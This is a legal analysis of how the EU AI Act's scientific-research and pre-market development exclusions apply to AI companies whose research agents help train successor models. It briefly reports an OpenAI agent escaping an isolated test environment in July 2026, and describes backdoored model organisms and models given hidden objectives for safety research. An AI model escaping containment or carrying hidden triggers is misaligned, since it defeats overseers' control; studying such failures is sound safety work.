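# The EU AI Act's research and development exclusions and AI-driven research inside AI companies

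## What the AI Act excludes, and how AI companies use AI to build their next models

The EU AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It is structured like product-safety law, with most duties beginning when a company sells an AI product, gives it away or starts to use it. The Act largely excludes research and development before that point, and AI built purely for science can remain excluded permanently.

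Those two exclusions fit a sequence in which a company develops a product, finishes it and puts it on sale. The largest AI companies now only partly follow this sequence. They use AI agents every day to work on their next models, and a model can do this work without ever being released to customers. This raises the question of whether the law ever starts to apply to AI that is always doing research.

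What the AI Act excludes depends largely on a few phrases in Article 2, which sets the Act's scope, and on the definitions in Article 3. Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* reproduces both articles from the official consolidated text of 27 July 2026.

### The wording of the two exclusions

Article 2(1) lists whom the Act covers. It begins with providers "placing on the market or putting into service AI systems" in the Union, or placing general-purpose AI models on the market there, wherever those providers are based. A provider is a person or body that develops a system or model, or commissions one, and then places it on the market or puts the system into service under its own name.

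An AI system is software that infers from its input how to produce outputs such as content or decisions. In practice it consists of a model plus the tools, interfaces and permissions around it. A general-purpose AI model, such as the large language models behind chatbots, can perform a wide range of tasks, and developers can build it into many systems. Article 2(1) also covers deployers, meaning organisations that use an AI system under their own authority, if they are in the Union or somebody uses the system's output there.

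Article 2(6), the scientific research exclusion, exempts from the Act AI systems and models, "including their output", that are "specifically developed and put into service" with scientific research and development as their "sole purpose". A system must therefore have been developed for scientific research as well as used for it, and it can have no second purpose. Article 3 does not define scientific research, so it is open to argument whether a company's commercial research can ever qualify. Article 2(6) sets no time limit.

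The development exclusion in Article 2(8) covers "any research, testing or development activity regarding AI systems or AI models" that takes place "prior to their being placed on the market or put into service". The purpose of the activity is irrelevant, so commercial research qualifies as much as academic research. There is no time limit before release or use, so a company that trains a model for five years without releasing or using it is outside the Act for all five. Other Union law, such as data protection law, applies throughout. The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions.

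Recital 25, as reproduced by AI Act Explorer, explains both paragraphs on the grounds that the Act should support innovation, respect freedom of science and avoid undermining research and development. Recitals are the numbered preamble of an EU law. Courts use them to interpret the articles, but recitals cannot override the articles. Recital 25 also distinguishes scientific research on AI from "product-oriented research, testing and development activity". Only the development exclusion covers product-oriented research.

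The same recital adds two provisos that matter for AI companies. If research leads to an AI system that a company then sells or puts to use, that system must comply with the Act, even if its earlier development was excluded. Apart from AI built solely for science, "any other AI system that may be used for the conduct of any research" also remains subject to the Act, so an ordinary AI tool is not exempt merely because scientists or engineers do research with it. This second proviso refers only to AI systems, not to models.

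A company can argue in two ways that the Act excludes its research agent, an AI system that carries out research tasks such as writing training code or running experiments. It can argue that the agent's only purpose is science, in which case the exclusion lasts as long as that remains true. Or it can argue that the agent is still under development and that nobody has yet placed it on the market or put it into service. The first argument is weaker if the company trains models to sell them, because it then has an obvious purpose besides science. The second gets harder to sustain once hundreds of employees rely on the agent every day.

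### Two events, and why models differ from systems

"Placing on the market" means making a system or model available on the Union market for the first time. "Making available" means supplying it for distribution or use on that market "in the course of a commercial activity", whether paid or free. Launching a public chatbot qualifies, as does selling programmers access to a model. On an ordinary reading, a company does not supply a model to a market by giving its own engineers access to it.

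"Putting into service" fills that gap, but only for systems. It means supplying an AI system for its intended purpose, either "for first use directly to the deployer" or "for own use in the Union". A bank that builds a tool to sort loan applications and starts using it in its own offices has put the tool into service, even if it never sells a copy. The term could also cover a research agent that an AI company builds for its own staff in the Union. Lawyers use "internal deployment" to mean a developer's use of its own model or system inside the company, whether or not the company ever releases it.

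The condition about intended purpose is of limited help with internal tools. Article 3(12) defines intended purpose as the use the provider intends, as specified in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. A company that writes an agent for itself has no sales materials and perhaps no formal instructions. It could describe the agent as an experiment indefinitely, and a regulator would have to argue from what the staff actually do with it.

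On the face of the text, a general-purpose model comes under the Act only when a provider places it on the market, while an AI system can also come under it by being put into service. The definition of putting into service mentions only AI systems, and three other provisions match it. Article 1(2), which lists the Act's subject matter, refers to the marketing, putting into service and use of systems, but only to the marketing of general-purpose models. Article 2(1) makes the same distinction, as does the definition of a provider, who "puts the AI system into service". Because the pattern appears in four provisions, it is unlikely to be a drafting mistake.

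This is sensible because a system has a purpose and a user, and can harm people whether the user bought it or built it, while a model is closer to a component. A model normally reaches people through the systems that contain it, and a company that builds on another company's model needs information from the supplier, so rules about supply suit that relationship well.

The exclusions suit systemic-risk models less well. These are the most advanced general-purpose models, and their providers have extra safety duties. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Article 3(65) ties systemic risk to a model's reach "or" to its actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects. A model with no customers has little reach, but it could still cause harm from inside the company's network. The definition therefore covers risks that can arise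 before a model is placed on the market, which is when the provider's duties begin.

Three details complicate this picture. The first is that both exclusions refer to AI models being "put into service", an event that the definitions reserve for systems. The drafters may have used one phrase for systems and models together and meant each event to apply where it can. Or a model may count as put into service once a company starts using a system that contains it. The second reading would end the development exclusion sooner, but it would not by itself create any duty for the model's provider, because Article 2(1) would still require that the provider place the model on the market.

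Article 3(63), which defines a general-purpose AI model, also makes an exception for models used "for research, development or prototyping activities" before their release on the market. An unreleased model used only for research may therefore not legally count as a general-purpose AI model, whatever it can do. Unlike Article 2(8), this exception mentions only the market and not putting into service. Recital 97 addresses models that a company uses for its own internal processes, and commentators who think the Act covers unreleased models rely on it heavily.

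### Where the wording came from

The exclusions were added during the Act's negotiation and were not in the Commission's 2021 proposal. According to European Sources Online, the Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted its position on 6 December 2022, and the European Parliament followed on 14 June 2023. Negotiators reached an informal agreement on 9 December 2023. Parliament endorsed the agreement on 13 March 2024 and the Council on 21 May. The two institutions signed the Act on 13 June 2024, and it appeared in the Official Journal on 12 July.

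An undated draft of Article 2 on a website of the search company Algolia lists the scientific research exclusion as paragraph 5a and the development exclusion as paragraph 5b. These are working numbers for text that negotiators inserted after an existing paragraph 5. The draft already covers general-purpose AI models, so it probably dates from late in the process. Its substance is the same as that of the law in force, but it refers to "research, testing and development activity" where the final text uses "or" instead of "and". Somebody might have argued that "and" meant the exclusion required all three together. The final wording rules out that reading, though the change may have been only editorial.

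The stated reasons for the exclusions are in recital 25 and concern science and innovation in general. The recital's second proviso addresses AI used as a research tool, but nothing in the recital covers AI that helps build its own replacement.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act with effect from 27 July 2026 but left the exclusions in Article 2(6) and 2(8) unchanged. In Article 2, it replaced paragraph 2, on products under other safety laws, and paragraph 7, on data protection, and added paragraph 13, on overlaps with sectoral rules. In Article 3, it changed the definition of a safety component and added definitions of smaller companies, but it did not change the definitions of provider, placing on the market, putting into service or general-purpose AI model. The law firm Osborne Clarke's comparison of the old and new texts, *Amendments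 made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows that the wording of both exclusions stayed the same.

This is weak evidence of approval. The Omnibus was a simplification measure, intended mainly to give companies more time to comply with the rules on high-risk systems, and its recitals do not discuss research exclusions or internal deployment. After the amendment, however, arguments about the 2024 wording still apply to current law.

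### How a model helps to build its successor

The research these paragraphs exclude has changed considerably since 2024. Suppose a company connects a working model, A, to its code, internal documentation and a computing cluster, and gives it permission to edit files and launch jobs. A is now the core of an AI system, a research agent. A researcher asks the agent whether a change in the training data would improve results. The agent writes the code for a small experiment, starts the runs, monitors them for faults and reports what happened. It may also propose the next experiment.

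People then choose which changes to keep and build them into the training run of a larger model, B. The agent also monitors that run and writes some of its code. When B is more capable than A, engineers give B the same tools and permissions, and B takes over A's work, starting with helping to develop C. B and C are successor models, meaning models that research agents running on an earlier model helped to design or train.

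Every stage of this loop involves two models, and the law may treat them differently. While A helps to train B, the work is plainly research and development "regarding" B, and B is not yet on the market, so the development exclusion covers that work. It is much less clear whether the exclusion also covers A, which is being used to do the work and is not under development in any ordinary sense. That depends on whether the company has already put the agent built on A into service. If a company never releases any of its models, the exclusion covers each one while it is being built, but it is doubtful whether the exclusion still applies once that model is used to build the next.

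OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published on 6 September 2026, is the most detailed account of such a loop in practice. It describes how researchers design improvements, write evaluations to measure them and write the infrastructure to test them at scale. They also catch bugs and unsafe behaviour during training, and integrate the ideas that work into a core training run. A failure at any of these steps can hold up the whole process.

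Agents now take part in most of this. OpenAI used a scheme from the research group Epoch AI to sort the agents' work into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. In January 2026 most of the agents' work was writing research and infrastructure code. By August every category had grown, notably technical help and the monitoring of runs. High-level planning was still a minimal share of the work. OpenAI says people still set research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system.

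Until June 2026, agents in OpenAI's research organisation ran for fewer total hours than its human staff worked. By mid-August, they ran for the equivalent of 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday. Running time is a poor measure of useful research, since an agent can run for hours and fail, but it is a fair measure of how continuously the agents are used. A claim that the agents are merely being tested would have to rest on how continuous that use is.

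OpenAI also announced in September that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". It used the term to mean a system that can complete clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take an experienced researcher several days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

OpenAI published newer figures on 18 November in its second *Research acceleration* report (2026). EconoTimes summarised them in *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). On research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents succeeded without human help in an estimated 46% of cases in October, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the estimate rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, so the rise does not show how much the agents themselves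 improved.

Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded unaided in an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but in only 25% of those that involved writing code for inference and serving, the software that runs a finished model for its users. Udinmwen (2026) noted the same contrast in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. These figures are OpenAI's estimates for its own agents, and they indicate that people still direct much of the work. In the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks of the previous six months had needed at least one human intervention.

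Still, in a hypothetical survey that EconoTimes describes, the median researcher would give up 30% of the team's computing power, or 40% of its headcount, to keep the agents. Median daily use per researcher was worth $2,400 at OpenAI's list prices in October, and use at the 90th percentile was worth $23,000. A court or regulator deciding whether a company had put such agents into service would find it hard, given these figures, to call them prototypes. But the figures do not settle the question, because they cover OpenAI's research organisation as a whole and do not separate use in the Union from use elsewhere.

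According to the September report, OpenAI restricted work with its Astra model to more secure research environments on 7 August, after preliminary evidence that the model might have critical hacking capabilities. In the following week, the computing power used for Astra-class models in the reinforcement-learning work that OpenAI analysed fell by 59.2%. The computing power used for other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the drop. The AI Act's heaviest duties apply to individual models, so a duty that applies to one model may shift a company's research loop to other models without slowing it much.

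### Which duties apply now

Different parts of the Act start to apply on different dates, and the 2026 amendments changed some of those dates. The dates below come from the amending regulation and from Article 113 as amended, which Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces in part.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Prohibited practices; duty to support AI literacy among staff |
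| 2 August 2025 | Duties of providers of general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules, including transparency duties and fines for providers of general-purpose AI models |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate material or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Main rules for stand-alone high-risk systems |
| 2 August 2028 | Main rules for high-risk systems in regulated products |

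The duties for general-purpose models have been in force for well over a year. For the first twelve months, the Commission could not fine providers who ignored them. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine providers, demand documents, evaluate models and request corrective measures, acting through its AI Office, which supervises these providers. An OpenAI research incident in July 2026 involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, gave the Commission reason to use these powers almost as soon as it had them. Providers can show how they comply by following the Code of Practice, a voluntary code from 2025. The Omnibus postponed none of this, and Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* notes that it did not suspend or defer the general-purpose model duties that already applied.

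The Omnibus did postpone most of the rules on high-risk systems, until December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for those in regulated products. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* lists the fields in which a stand-alone system can be high-risk: biometrics, critical infrastructure, employment, education, access to essential services, law enforcement, migration and justice. AI research is not among them, so the delay should make little difference to research agents. An agent that writes training code would probably not be high-risk even after the rules take effect, unless the company also used it for something on the list, such as evaluating its employees.

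If a regulator established that a company had put its research agent into service in the Union, the immediate consequences would be modest. The company would have to support AI literacy among the staff who work with the agent and avoid the practices the Act prohibits. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists these practices, which mostly concern manipulation, surveillance and abusive images. Transparency duties might also apply to some of the agent's output. None of these rules would require the company to assess whether the agent could sabotage a training run or escape its controls. Such duties fall under the rules for systemic-risk models, which, as written, apply only once the provider places the model on the market.

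The Omnibus did change who would supervise such an agent. Under its recital 31, the AI Office should have exclusive competence, with some exceptions, over AI systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company or corporate group developed both. That competence extends to deployers within the group. So if an AI company built a research agent on its own model and gave it to its own staff, the AI Office, which already supervises the company's general-purpose models, would normally supervise the agent too.

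## A model still in training and testing

Suppose a company is planning, pre-training, fine-tuning and testing a new model, B, and nobody yet uses B for work. This is the easiest case for the development exclusion. The company has neither placed B on the market nor put it into service, so Article 2(8) keeps the work outside the AI Act, however capable B turns out to be.

The case is harder because companies commonly use existing models to do much of this work, and they often start using the new model before its training has ended.

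### What the exclusion covers, and what ends it

*Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026), a chapter of a legal commentary on the Act, splits the work before deployment into three stages. In planning, developers experiment with model architectures, training algorithms and datasets. Pre-training then produces a base model, and post-training improves it through fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and safety training. Pistillo thinks it is unclear whether the exclusion covers all of these activities or only some. Apollo Research, an organisation that studies the risks of advanced AI, had earlier taken the view that all three stages fall outside the Act.

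The firmer view seems right for most purposes. The word "any" in Article 2(8) is broad, and it is hard to think of a step in pre-training or post-training that is not research, testing or development. Evaluation counts too, since the European Commission's *Article 3* page defines testing data as data for an independent evaluation that confirms a system's expected performance before its release or first use. The exclusion is more doubtful for work that is not tied to a particular unreleased model. If a company assembles one dataset both to train B and to update a model it already sells, the exclusion cannot cover the update, because that model is already on the market.

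Wernick and Meding (2025), in *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices*, reach a similar result through a different reading of the Act. They point out that Article 2(8) refers to AI models without mentioning general-purpose ones, and they think general-purpose models have their own research exceptions, chiefly the one in the Article 3(63) definition. While B is only in training, the company is outside the Act under either reading. The difference between the readings matters more once somebody uses the model.

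The exclusion ends when the company places B on the market or puts it into service. Launching B would place it on the market, and publishing an early version might too. Wernick and Meding argue that a researcher who uploads a model to a public repository may be placing it on the market, even if the download is free. They also interpret the commercial activity requirement broadly, and a company that sells AI would find it hard to deny that it meets this requirement.

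To define "putting into service", Pistillo draws on the Blue Guide, the Commission's general guide to EU product rules. According to the guide, a product is put into service when the end user first uses it in the Union for its intended purpose. A single use can therefore end the exclusion, even if the product is unfinished.

The earlier work does not become unlawful when the exclusion ends. A company that intends to release B still has reason to prepare during development, because some of a provider's duties concern work done in that period. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act* (2025) reports that the Commission acknowledged this in a question-and-answer paper and gave the documentation of training and testing as one example.

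### Work on a model and work by a model

The exclusion covers activity "regarding" a model, meaning work done on the model, but not the use of that model as a tool for working on something else. Pistillo explicitly distinguishes Article 2(8), which concerns the research, testing and development that come before an AI model or system is deployed, from the scientific research exclusion, which concerns the use of AI to produce research.

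The grammar of the paragraph supports this. In "prior to their being placed on the market", the word "their" refers to the systems or models under development, so their release is the one that matters. Recital 25, as given on AI Act Explorer, also supports this reading. It refers to research "on" systems or models when it explains the development exclusion, while its separate proviso on research tools keeps most such tools within the Act.

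Suppose a research agent built on an earlier model, A, launches B's training run. The exclusion covers the launch as work on B, but the launch is also a use of A. If customers can already buy access to A, the exclusion ended for A when the company released it, and using A to develop something new does not restore the exclusion. If the company has never released A, whether the Act covers A depends on whether the company has put the agent into service.

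A company could object that this splits one event in two. Under Article 2(8), the Act does not apply to "any" development activity regarding an unreleased model, and the agent's launch of B's training run is such an activity. Read literally, the exclusion would cover the whole activity, including the tools.

This reading would exempt too much. A coding agent on general sale would fall outside the Act whenever a customer used it to build an AI system, even though the agent itself had not changed. AI companies would also have little need for the scientific research exclusion, which has a strict "sole purpose" condition, because Article 2(8) is easier to satisfy and would already cover any agent that worked on an unreleased model. A court would probably reject the literal reading for these reasons, but it would have to rely partly on recital 25 because the wording of Article 2(8) alone does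 not quite rule the reading out.

The distinction is less secure for models than for systems. Article 3(63) makes an exception for unreleased models "used for" research, which could describe a model that does research as easily as one that researchers study. The company could invoke that exception for an unreleased A, even while A works all day on B. The argument does not apply to the agent, because it is an AI system, which the Act defines separately.

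### When use is also a test

A company might accept the distinction and reply that using A for research is also work on A, because every task tests it. If the agent writes training code for B, the engineers learn how well A writes training code. OpenAI's success rates for its agents come from tracking real research tasks, and a company could hardly learn how an agent handles a project of several days from short exercises alone. On this argument, the exclusion covers both the agent's work on B and the engineers' testing of A.

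The reply would apply equally to products in service, because companies learn from those too. Article 3(25) defines a post-market monitoring system as the activities through which a provider collects and reviews experience from AI systems it has placed on the market or put into service. Those AI systems stay in service while the provider studies them. So the company must show both that it learns something from A's work and that this learning comes before the agent's first use for its intended purpose.

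Engineers are clearly testing the agent if they give it a research problem they have already solved, compare its answer with theirs and discard the code it wrote. If they put code the agent wrote into B's training run because they need it, the agent has clearly done the job they built it for, even if they also recorded how well it performed.

A trial on live tasks falls somewhere between testing and ordinary use. Ten engineers might use the agent for two weeks and check everything it produces before relying on it. A written plan with an end date would support the company's claim that the trial is a test. The claim would be much weaker if B's training schedule depended on the agent.

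The company has a better argument if it designed the model for somebody else. Suppose it is developing a customer-service assistant, and its engineers occasionally ask the unfinished assistant to fix code. The intended purpose is customer service, so fixing code is arguably not the first use that counts. The argument is weaker for an agent with access to the company's own code and computing cluster, because it is hard to see what purpose it could have other than internal work. Pistillo writes that if a provider intended to deploy a system internally, internal deployment is arguably its intended purpose.

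### Snapshots that staff use before training ends

Companies sometimes start using a model before they finish training it. Pistillo quotes the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which is Anthropic's report on the model's testing and safety. According to the card, Anthropic deployed several snapshots of the model during late-stage training for "provisional internal use and evaluation, with increasingly broad uptake as time went on". A snapshot, or checkpoint, is a saved copy of the model's parameters at one point in training.

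Pistillo gives other examples. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before its release. Anthropic used versions of Claude Opus 4.7 "substantially" before deploying it, and OpenAI used a pre-final version of GPT-5.5 internally, according to the model's card. Pistillo also cites a report on February and March 2026 in which METR, an evaluation organisation, put companies' best internal models about two months ahead of the best public ones on average.

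Anthropic's sentence on Opus 4.6 does not settle whether the exclusion applies, because Anthropic was not writing in the Act's terms. The words "provisional" and "evaluation" suggest testing, which the exclusion covers. But the card also lists "use", and the growing uptake suggests that employees found the snapshots helpful in their work. Under the Act, a company puts a system into service for its own use only if that use is in the Union, and the sentence does not show whether anybody used the snapshots there.

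It is technically easy to use a checkpoint while still developing it. Engineers copy the parameters, build the fixed copy into an agent, and continue training the original, which is not itself used. If the law treats each version separately, the company has put the agent containing the copy into service, and the exclusion still covers the continuing training.

The law might instead treat every snapshot as the same model, so that putting one to work would end the exclusion for B as a whole. One engineer's use of a snapshot in March could then end the exclusion for the training in April and May. Wernick and Meding similarly warn that when researchers publish a model alongside a paper, the entire project might come under the Act too early, which they think would help neither science nor product development.

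Treating versions separately seems the better reading, because Article 2(8) excludes activities rather than models, and companies commonly develop one version of a product while people use another. Under this reading, a company still could not avoid the Act by calling every version a snapshot, because the agent its staff use would be in service.

The Act is less clear about what happens when engineers replace the snapshot inside a working agent with a newer one. The Act's term for a major change to a system is "substantial modification", but the definition depends on the assessment that high-risk systems must pass. A research agent normally has no such assessment, so the Act provides no ready test for whether the updated agent is a new system, with its own completed period of development, or the old one still in service.

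Continual training would make this problem routine. A company might update a model every night on records of the day's work and run its agents on the updated version the next morning. No version would be final, so the company might argue that the model is always under development and that the exclusion never ends.

The wording does not support that argument. Under Article 2(8), the exclusion ends with release or use, whether or not training is complete. Article 3(1) says that an AI system "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", so a system can keep changing while in service. Wernick and Meding cite the same phrase to argue that it may be impossible to say when an AI system is a finished product. If they are right, "prior to" cannot sensibly mean "before the model is finished".

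Under continual training, the exclusion would cover each night's update for a few hours, until the agents began work in the morning. It would not cover their work during the day, even though that work produces the next night's training data. Each version would have the same relationship to the next as A has to B.

### Testing in real-world conditions

Under the last sentence of Article 2(8), the exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions", so a company can lose its protection even while B is unfinished. Article 3(57) defines such testing as the temporary testing of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or other simulated environment, to gather reliable data and verify that the system conforms to the Act's requirements. The test does not count as placing the system on the market or putting it into service if the provider meets all the conditions of Article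 57 or Article 60.

These rules suit a hospital testing a diagnostic tool on real patients. Article 60 requires a testing plan and limits a test to six months, which can be extended once by six more. The European Commission's *Recital 141* page adds that competent staff should oversee the test, and that it should be possible to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. The provider should also delete the personal data of participants who withdraw.

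The definition mentions only AI systems, so it does not cover a model on its own. This gap is small in practice, because engineers who give a model tools for a test have usually turned it into a system. A bigger limitation is that Article 60 covers only high-risk systems. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 60* shows that these were originally the stand-alone kinds. The Digital Omnibus, published in the Official Journal of the European Union, extended the article to AI in many regulated products, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 60a* lets member states allow similar tests for others. A research agent would not normally belong to any of these groups.

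Article 57, which governs regulatory sandboxes, is more promising for such an agent. In a sandbox, a company develops and tests a system for a limited time under a plan agreed with a public authority. The Omnibus allows the AI Office to run a sandbox for systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. A research agent built on a company's own model appears to qualify, though small and medium-sized companies would have priority. The Omnibus does not require AI companies to apply.

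It is unclear whether a test connected to the internet could fall under the exception. *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny*, an article on HealthManagement.org, describes the boundary between laboratory development and real-world testing as often blurred, and tests on the open internet are a good example. Engineers might build an agent on the unreleased B and ask it to research a question on public websites. The engineers may be sitting in a laboratory, but the agent could send messages to strangers or overload a real website's server.

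Even so, the test may not meet the rest of the definition, because the engineers may want to know how capable B is rather than whether the agent conforms to the Act. An evaluation of B's hacking skills fits even less well, because it usually measures what someone could do by misusing the model rather than by using it for its intended purpose. On a strict reading, a hacking test on a live network therefore keeps the exclusion, even though a trial of recruitment software on real applicants does not.

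That is an odd result if the exception exists to protect people outside the laboratory. The strict reading is still more likely to prevail, because the Act defines the phrase used in Article 2(8) and courts usually follow a definition. A regulator could argue instead for the phrase's ordinary meaning, which would cover both tests.

If the broader reading did prevail, the company would lose the exclusion but would not automatically have any new duties. A regulator would still have to show that the Act imposed a duty on the company in relation to the tested system, for instance because the test also amounted to putting the system into service. If the company failed to meet the conditions in Articles 57 and 60, it would have no guarantee that the test did not count as putting the system into service, but that failure would not prove that the test did count.

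An agent may also escape a test environment that was meant to be isolated, as happened in the OpenAI incident of July 2026. The exception fits such an accident poorly, because the definition describes a test that someone intended to run in the real world.

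## A model built only for scientific experiments

Some models have no connection to a product. A research team might fine-tune a small language model to behave normally until a certain word appears in its input, and then to write harmful code. The team would then apply standard safety training and check whether the harmful behaviour persists. Researchers call a model with a deliberate flaw like this a model organism, after the animals that biologists study in laboratories. Another team might train a sparse model, in which most of the connections have a strength of zero, because it is easier to trace how such a model arrives at an answer.

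The development exclusion covers the work while the teams are building these models. It is less certain to apply once they run the planned experiments, because that might count as using the models for their intended purpose, and so as putting them into service. The scientific research exclusion in Article 2(6) can keep the models outside the AI Act even after they are put into service.

This makes little practical difference to the two models. Neither would be high-risk, and both are probably too limited to be general-purpose models, so few duties would apply to them anyway. It would matter much more if the same paragraph covered the agents that an AI company uses to develop its next model.

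### The conditions in Article 2(6)

Meszaros, Huys and Ioannidis (2026), in *Challenges in applying the EU AI act research exemptions*, find four conditions in the paragraph. The system must be finished, put into service, built for research, and used for research.

A commercial screening tool that a hospital buys and uses only for research fails the "specifically developed" condition. Meszaros and colleagues conclude that the Act still applies to it, in line with recital 25's rule on other AI used for research. The same is true of a commercial chatbot when a team at the company that developed it studies its inner workings, because the company developed the chatbot to sell it, even if the study is purely scientific.

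Researchers often make a model organism by fine-tuning a copy of an existing general model, which may be a commercial product. The copy can still qualify for the research exclusion if it legally counts as a separate model, since the researchers made it only for their experiment. But the Act does not specify how much they must change the original for the copy to count as separate. Retraining a model to hide a flaw is plausibly enough, but giving a commercial model new instructions is not.

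Recital 109 suggests a broader exemption, in which people who "develop or use" general-purpose models for scientific research need not comply with the duties of model providers. Research use alone might then be enough to qualify. Pistillo rejects this reading because a recital cannot override Article 2(6), and he cites a long line of EU court judgments in support.

In *Position*, the latest version of their paper, Wernick and Meding (2026) take "put into service" to cover in-house research and direct use by a research collaborator. They therefore consider the exclusion very narrow, since modern research often involves many institutions.

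A sparse model that helps researchers understand neural networks and also answers customers' questions fails the "sole purpose" condition. Meszaros and colleagues point out that developers' goals can change and that their original intent can be difficult to prove. In their example, developers start building a tool to detect melanoma, then decide partway through to finish it and use it only for research. On a strict reading, the exclusion should not apply to this tool, although Meszaros and colleagues think that result would be illogical.

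The opposite change matters more for AI companies. Suppose a company builds a model organism for an experiment, and a year later uses it to generate training data for a commercial model. Putting into service refers to a system's first use, so on a very literal reading only the experiment counts. The company could then run one genuine experiment and afterwards use the model for anything. A court would be unlikely to accept this reading. It could hold that the company had given the system a new intended purpose and put it into service again for that purpose.

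### Scientific research and product-oriented research

The remaining condition is that the purpose must be "scientific research and development", which the Act does not define. Meszaros and colleagues note that EU law has no harmonised definition of scientific research. The best clue is recital 25, which contrasts scientific research with product-oriented research. Pistillo infers that research is scientific, for the purposes of Article 2(6), when it is not product-oriented. He also mentions that the phrase might refer to scientific projects more broadly, and not to AI research at all.

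Pistillo looks to REACH, the EU's 2006 regulation on chemicals, to make this contrast more specific. REACH also distinguishes scientific research from research aimed at products, and it exempts scientific research from some of its obligations and restrictions. The table describes both categories, with examples from European Chemicals Agency guidance and the AI counterparts Pistillo suggests.

| | Scientific research and development | Product and process orientated research and development |
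|---|---|---|
| Definition in REACH | Experiments, analysis or research under controlled conditions, using less than one tonne of a substance a year | Scientific development related to product development or to the further development of a substance |
| Examples from chemistry | Laboratory experiments, routine quality control, in vitro diagnostics | Scaling up a production process in a pilot plant or in full production; investigating possible applications |
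| Suggested AI counterparts | Model organisms; research into how models work internally | Reinforcement-learning methods that fix weaknesses in current systems; better use of graphics chips |

Pistillo draws two criteria from this comparison, scale and purpose. Scientific AI research should take place under controlled conditions and in laboratory-sized amounts, and it should not aim to enhance or scale up AI capabilities, AI products or the process of training models.

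Both types of model described above do well on this test. Pistillo notes that the researchers who proposed model organisms described them as "in vitro" demonstrations of dangerous failures. He cites experiments in which researchers trained models with hidden backdoors to see whether safety training removes them, and gave a model a secret objective to see whether auditors could detect it. For sparse models, he cites work in which OpenAI trained models similar to the now outdated GPT-2 and forced most of their weights to zero. He also cites a biology model that Google DeepMind and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute built, which simulates how a fruit fly walks and flies, to study how brain, body and environment produce behaviour.

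In most of these examples, researchers study the model itself. A research agent is a tool for studying something else, and the fruit fly model is closer to that role. Article 2(6) can cover both objects of study and tools, since a purpose-built scientific instrument also has a scientific purpose. But excluding a model organism does not mean that the agent that designed the experiment is also excluded.

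### Objections to the comparison with chemicals

The limit of one tonne a year has no obvious equivalent in AI. Computing power is the natural candidate, but the Act sets no computing limit for research. The idea of controlled conditions is easier to apply to AI. Under the chemicals agency's guidance, conditions are controlled if procedures are in place to minimise or control the exposure of people and the environment, such as allowing only qualified people to use the substance or collecting the waste. An AI laboratory could cut a flawed model off from the internet, restrict access to it and delete it after the experiment.

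Pistillo doubts his own criterion of scale because some science is enormous. He cites the Human Brain Project and the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva. One paper announcing the discovery of the Higgs boson there had around 3,000 authors. Very advanced AI might support projects of this size, and strengthening the EU's scientific base is a treaty objective. A rule that only small experiments count as scientific would exclude some of the most valuable ones.

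The objection is stronger against a test based on size than against one based on control. CERN is vast, but its experiments take place inside a facility built to contain them. A court borrowing from REACH would do better to consider how well a laboratory controls its model than how big the model is. A control test would also suit safety research, since some kinds of misbehaviour may appear only in large and capable models. It would count against an agent that can edit a company's main codebase and start jobs across its computing cluster, unless the company had strong safeguards around the agent.

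Pistillo's objection to the criterion of purpose, that basic findings often end up in products, is harder to answer. He imagines an AI system that devises and tests a new way for models to learn, which the company then adopts as the architecture of its next generation of models. REACH does not help here because it does not seem to settle whether scale or purpose should take priority.

A court would probably look at the company's aim when it put the system into service. It would probably also look for evidence of that aim beyond the company's own description, because otherwise any company could call its work science. It might ask who chose the research questions, who received the results, and whether the team that trains commercial models was waiting for them. Hardly any successful research would be scientific if every later use in a product counted, so a model organism that shows safety training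 can fail would remain scientific even if the finding later led the company to improve its products. However, a system whose results go straight into each new training run would not count as scientific.

### The broader view in data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, supports the opposite conclusion. Pistillo reports that its recital 159 calls for a broad interpretation of scientific research that includes "technological development and demonstration", applied research and privately funded research. The recital does not mention scale. He credits the comparison to the legal scholar Michèle Finck, whose article *In Search of the Lost Research Exemption* (2025) examines the AI Act's exemptions.

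By this standard, much of the research at an AI company would be scientific. Private funding or a practical aim would not disqualify it. Testing a new training method could count as technological development, even if the company hoped to use the method in its next model.

But a broad definition has different consequences in the two laws. The GDPR relaxes certain rules for researchers without exempting them from the whole law. *Balancing Innovation and Regulation* (Bizzaro and Napolitano, 2025) explains that the GDPR permits further processing of data for scientific purposes that it would otherwise restrict, but requires safeguards such as anonymisation and proportionality assessments. Article 2(6) of the AI Act removes all of that Act's duties. Adopting the GDPR's broad definition without its safeguards would therefore give companies more freedom than the GDPR does.

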